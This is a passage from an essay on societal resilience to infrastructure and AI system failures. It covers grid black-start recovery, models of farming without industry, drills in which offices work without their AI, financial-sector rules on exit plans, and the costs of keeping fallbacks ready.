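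Several things made the recovery easier, though. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, rates the effect on the national grid as low because the outage was short and reached a very small share of Ukraine's customers. The rest of the country kept its power and could have helped. Sobczak and Behr add that the day was unusually warm, hospitals had generators, and residents were used to power cuts. One Ukrainian security specialist thought the attackers meant to give a warning, not to do lasting harm.

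SANS and E-ISAC found nothing in the attack method that would work only in Ukraine, but said the effects could differ elsewhere. A more automated grid with fewer field crews could take longer to restore. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access, keeping spare control devices, and being able to run the grid as separate islands while engineers rebuild the rest.

### Models of a world without electricity

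Help from outside was available in Ukraine and in every other case of recovery so far. To find out what might happen without it, researchers have modelled the loss of electricity and industry everywhere at once, which they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss. They usually assume the cause is a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack or an extreme pandemic, and none of the models is about AI.

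Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimate how much food farmers could grow. They used maps of current farming to work out how yields of four major crops vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. These crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. They then removed the inputs that depend on industry, in two phases:

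- **First year:** Electric irrigation pumps stop. Tractors still run, because stored diesel lasts about a year. Farmers share out leftover fertiliser, about an eighth of the normal amount, and slaughter most livestock except working animals.
- **Later years:** The diesel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and people and cattle do the work.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
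|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while yields in Africa would fall by about 26% on average because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs. The review *No Place to Hide?* finds more generally that societies become more vulnerable to such a disaster as they rely more on digital technology.

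Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, because they had no worldwide data on seeds or on whether farmers know how to work without machines. Many farmers buy new seed every year from companies that would have stopped producing it. An earlier estimate put the fall at 60%. The method is also weak because it compares places that farm differently today, and a field that has always gone without fertiliser differs from one that loses it overnight. It also gave the odd result that rice yields rise without pesticides.

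If the harvest halved, people could eat much of the corn and soy that farmers now feed to animals, so half the population would not necessarily starve. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. The beginning may be the most dangerous period, because the world's food reserves last only four to seven months and food still has to reach the people who need it.

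The risk of famine after a power outage depends heavily on how long the outage lasts and how food is distributed. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modeled five linked infrastructures in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. They concluded that a cyberattack on the US grid would seriously disrupt food supplies, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. If the grid took a year to recover, as it might after a high-altitude nuclear explosion, widespread famine would be possible.

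Food trade would also fall. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the later-year losses by cutting each country's exports in proportion to its harvest. In their model, most countries lost a quarter to a half of their imports, mainly from their usual trading partners. The model assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 40% still exports 60% of what it did before. A real government might instead ban exports to feed its own people, and others might copy it.

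These studies give some reason to think that humanity would survive even an extreme loss of infrastructure. Several share researchers with ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after disasters, so they are not fully independent. The studies also describe a harsher event than most AI failures. A nuclear pulse can destroy large transformers that take one to two years to replace, whereas a failed AI system would usually leave transformers, tractors and fertiliser plants intact.

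The models do not show whether people would still control their societies, because their assumptions already include a good deal of control. Somebody has to order the slaughter of livestock, divide the fertiliser, ration the diesel and send food to cities that have nothing to offer in return. Governments that could do all this would have kept much of their effective control, and without it yields might be lower and hunger worse than the models predict. Jehn and colleagues state that they did not model the wider effects on society. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual models of catastrophe for assuming that institutions keep working, and argue that a stable society depends on people's psychological capacity to cope.

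### Practising a restart

Electricity companies have the most developed plans for recovering from a total failure. To restart a dead grid, engineers first start a power station that needs no outside supply, often a hydroelectric one. They send its power along a line to a larger station, which can then start too. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too much demand at once would shut the stations down again. When several separately powered areas are running steadily, engineers join them. The 2025 restoration in Spain and Portugal followed this pattern, with help from neighbouring grids.

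Regulators require preparation for restarting a grid after a blackout. North American reliability rules make companies test each designated black-start unit at least once every three years. By the end of December 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. But companies test only the units, because testing the whole restart sequence would require blacking out a country.

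Texas came close to needing the whole sequence in February 2021, when a winter storm brought its grid within minutes of collapse. More than half of the 28 units set aside for a black start had outages or other trouble during the storm. These units were meant to be the grid's fallback, but the cold disabled many of them along with ordinary power stations.

In November 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Department of Energy brought utility engineers to Plum Island, New York, to restart a small isolated grid while a team of hackers kept attacking it. GridEx, a simulated attack on the North American grid held every two years, is much larger, with about 15,000 participants in 2023. It is a better test of whether hundreds of organisations can coordinate, but participants work through the response without cutting anyone's power, so the Plum Island exercise was a better test of whether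 the equipment and the engineers could do the job.

Data centres may complicate future restarts. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (2026) simulates a city that is short of power after a disaster and needs computing to restore its services. A fixed priority list for electricity worked poorly. Adjusting the data centre's share as conditions changed improved resilience by more than 20%, by the paper's own measure. If real cities behave like this, officials may have to choose between powering homes and powering the computers that speed up the recovery, and the choice would be easier in a city that could recover without the data centre.

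Outside the power industry, some of the best evidence comes from companies that unexpectedly lost the use of their computers. In March 2019, ransomware locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with sites in about 40 countries. The company refused to pay. Workers kept many plants going with printed instructions and manual controls, and some retired employees returned to help. Output in one large division still fell by about half at first, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars. In 20 years, the people who remember the manual methods will no longer be available to help.

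The city could learn something similar on purpose by disconnecting the pump software from one of its ten districts for a night. Suppose the whole crew needs six hours to get water flowing there by hand. Restoring all ten districts one after another would then take 60 hours, and if the water towers hold a day's supply, the crew would restore only four in time. A planner who didn't scale the drill's result to the whole city would overestimate its ability to recover.

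Offices can also practice making decisions without AI. Once a year, a benefits office could suspend its AI for a week and have officials decide urgent claims from the original files. Managers would learn how many claims staff can handle and whether anyone outside the supplier knows how to suspend the system. This would be especially useful for services that keep running but are no longer under people's control, because there would be no outage to reveal whether staff could take over.

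Drills still make participants look better prepared than they are, because staff usually know the date, managers have put extra people on shift, the neighbouring cities are unaffected, and everyone knows the drill will be over by morning. Sienicki and Sienicki accept recovery exercises as evidence about particular mechanisms, but note that applying the results to a civilisation-wide failure requires assumptions about which resources would survive and which dependencies the fallbacks share.

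### Rules on leaving a supplier

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring organisations to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. For any technology service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. Firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year, and regulators can require the most important firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems every three years.

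Britain's rules on critical third parties, which also took effect in January 2025, instead apply directly to suppliers that the Treasury has designated because their failure could threaten the financial system. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, rehearse its response to incidents, and prepare for an orderly end to its services. Separate rules require banks to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's sudden collapse.

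DORA's transition period would help a bank whose supplier wants to end the contract, much as notice helped the Pentagon replace Claude. It would do little if the supplier had gone bankrupt or its systems no longer worked. A stressed exit plan covers those cases, but only if the bank has an alternative to switch to.

Exit plans that look sound individually may also be impossible to carry out at the same time. Suppose three cloud companies have 40%, 30% and 30% of the market, and the largest fails. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each would have to expand by two-thirds, possibly within days. Customers may each have tested their own move successfully without anyone testing whether they could all move at once.

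There is still little evidence about the effects of these rules. In a 2024 trial before DORA took effect, about 1,000 firms submitted registers of their suppliers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check, though many of the others failed only a few. This suggests that firms found it hard even to list their dependencies in a usable form. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers that they can now inspect, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A year after the British rules began, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Amazon's outage in October 2025 disrupted some British banks, but the banks waited for the service to return, so the outage did not test their exit plans.

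Finance is also an unusual case, because supervisors already examine banks closely and can punish them. The EU's NIS2 directive requires water and energy companies to plan for continuity and manage risks from suppliers, but it has less detail on how to leave a supplier. A water company arguably needs a tested exit plan more than an insurer, because households can wait longer for an insurance payout than for water.

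### Paying for a fallback that sits idle

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* puts the cost of protecting the grid against solar storms and nuclear pulses at roughly $20 billion in the US and around $100 billion worldwide, or about $12 per person worldwide, paid once. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. The study also recommends a cheaper backup plan in case governments don't pay or the protection fails. It rejects storing several years' food as too expensive, and Moersdorf and colleagues add that buying so much could raise prices and make hunger worse now.

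A fallback can be worth its cost to society and still be a bad investment for the company that would have to maintain it. The water crew in the earlier example costs $1 million a year. If the software failure it guards against happened once in 20 years and cost residents $50 million but the water company only $5 million in lost fees and compensation, the crew would save residents an average of $2.5 million a year and the company $250,000. The company would therefore gain by dismissing the crew, even though residents benefit from keeping it.

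A government can close this gap by requiring the crew, by making the company liable for more of the damage, or by paying for the crew itself. Grid operators already do something like the third when they pay power stations to be ready for a black start and recover the cost from customers' bills. Armed forces have a stronger motive of their own, because they expect an enemy to attack whatever they depend on. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation.

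Cities can spend less on a fallback by sharing it. If ten cities split the cost of one crew, each would pay $100,000 a year, and the crew could go wherever the software had failed. This works well for isolated faults, but if all ten cities used the same AI model and a bad update stopped it everywhere, the one crew would have to cover all ten at once. The cities could reduce that risk by using different systems, but would then lose some of the savings from buying together.

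Backups for water and power have more natural supporters than ways to make decisions without AI, because residents notice dry taps and companies can calculate what an outage costs them. Keeping officials who can decide benefit claims without AI looks like an unnecessary expense as long as payments arrive on time. The managers who set the budget may also prefer a system that nobody else can easily question, so funding for these officials is more likely to continue if a court, an elected council or an independent auditor can require it.
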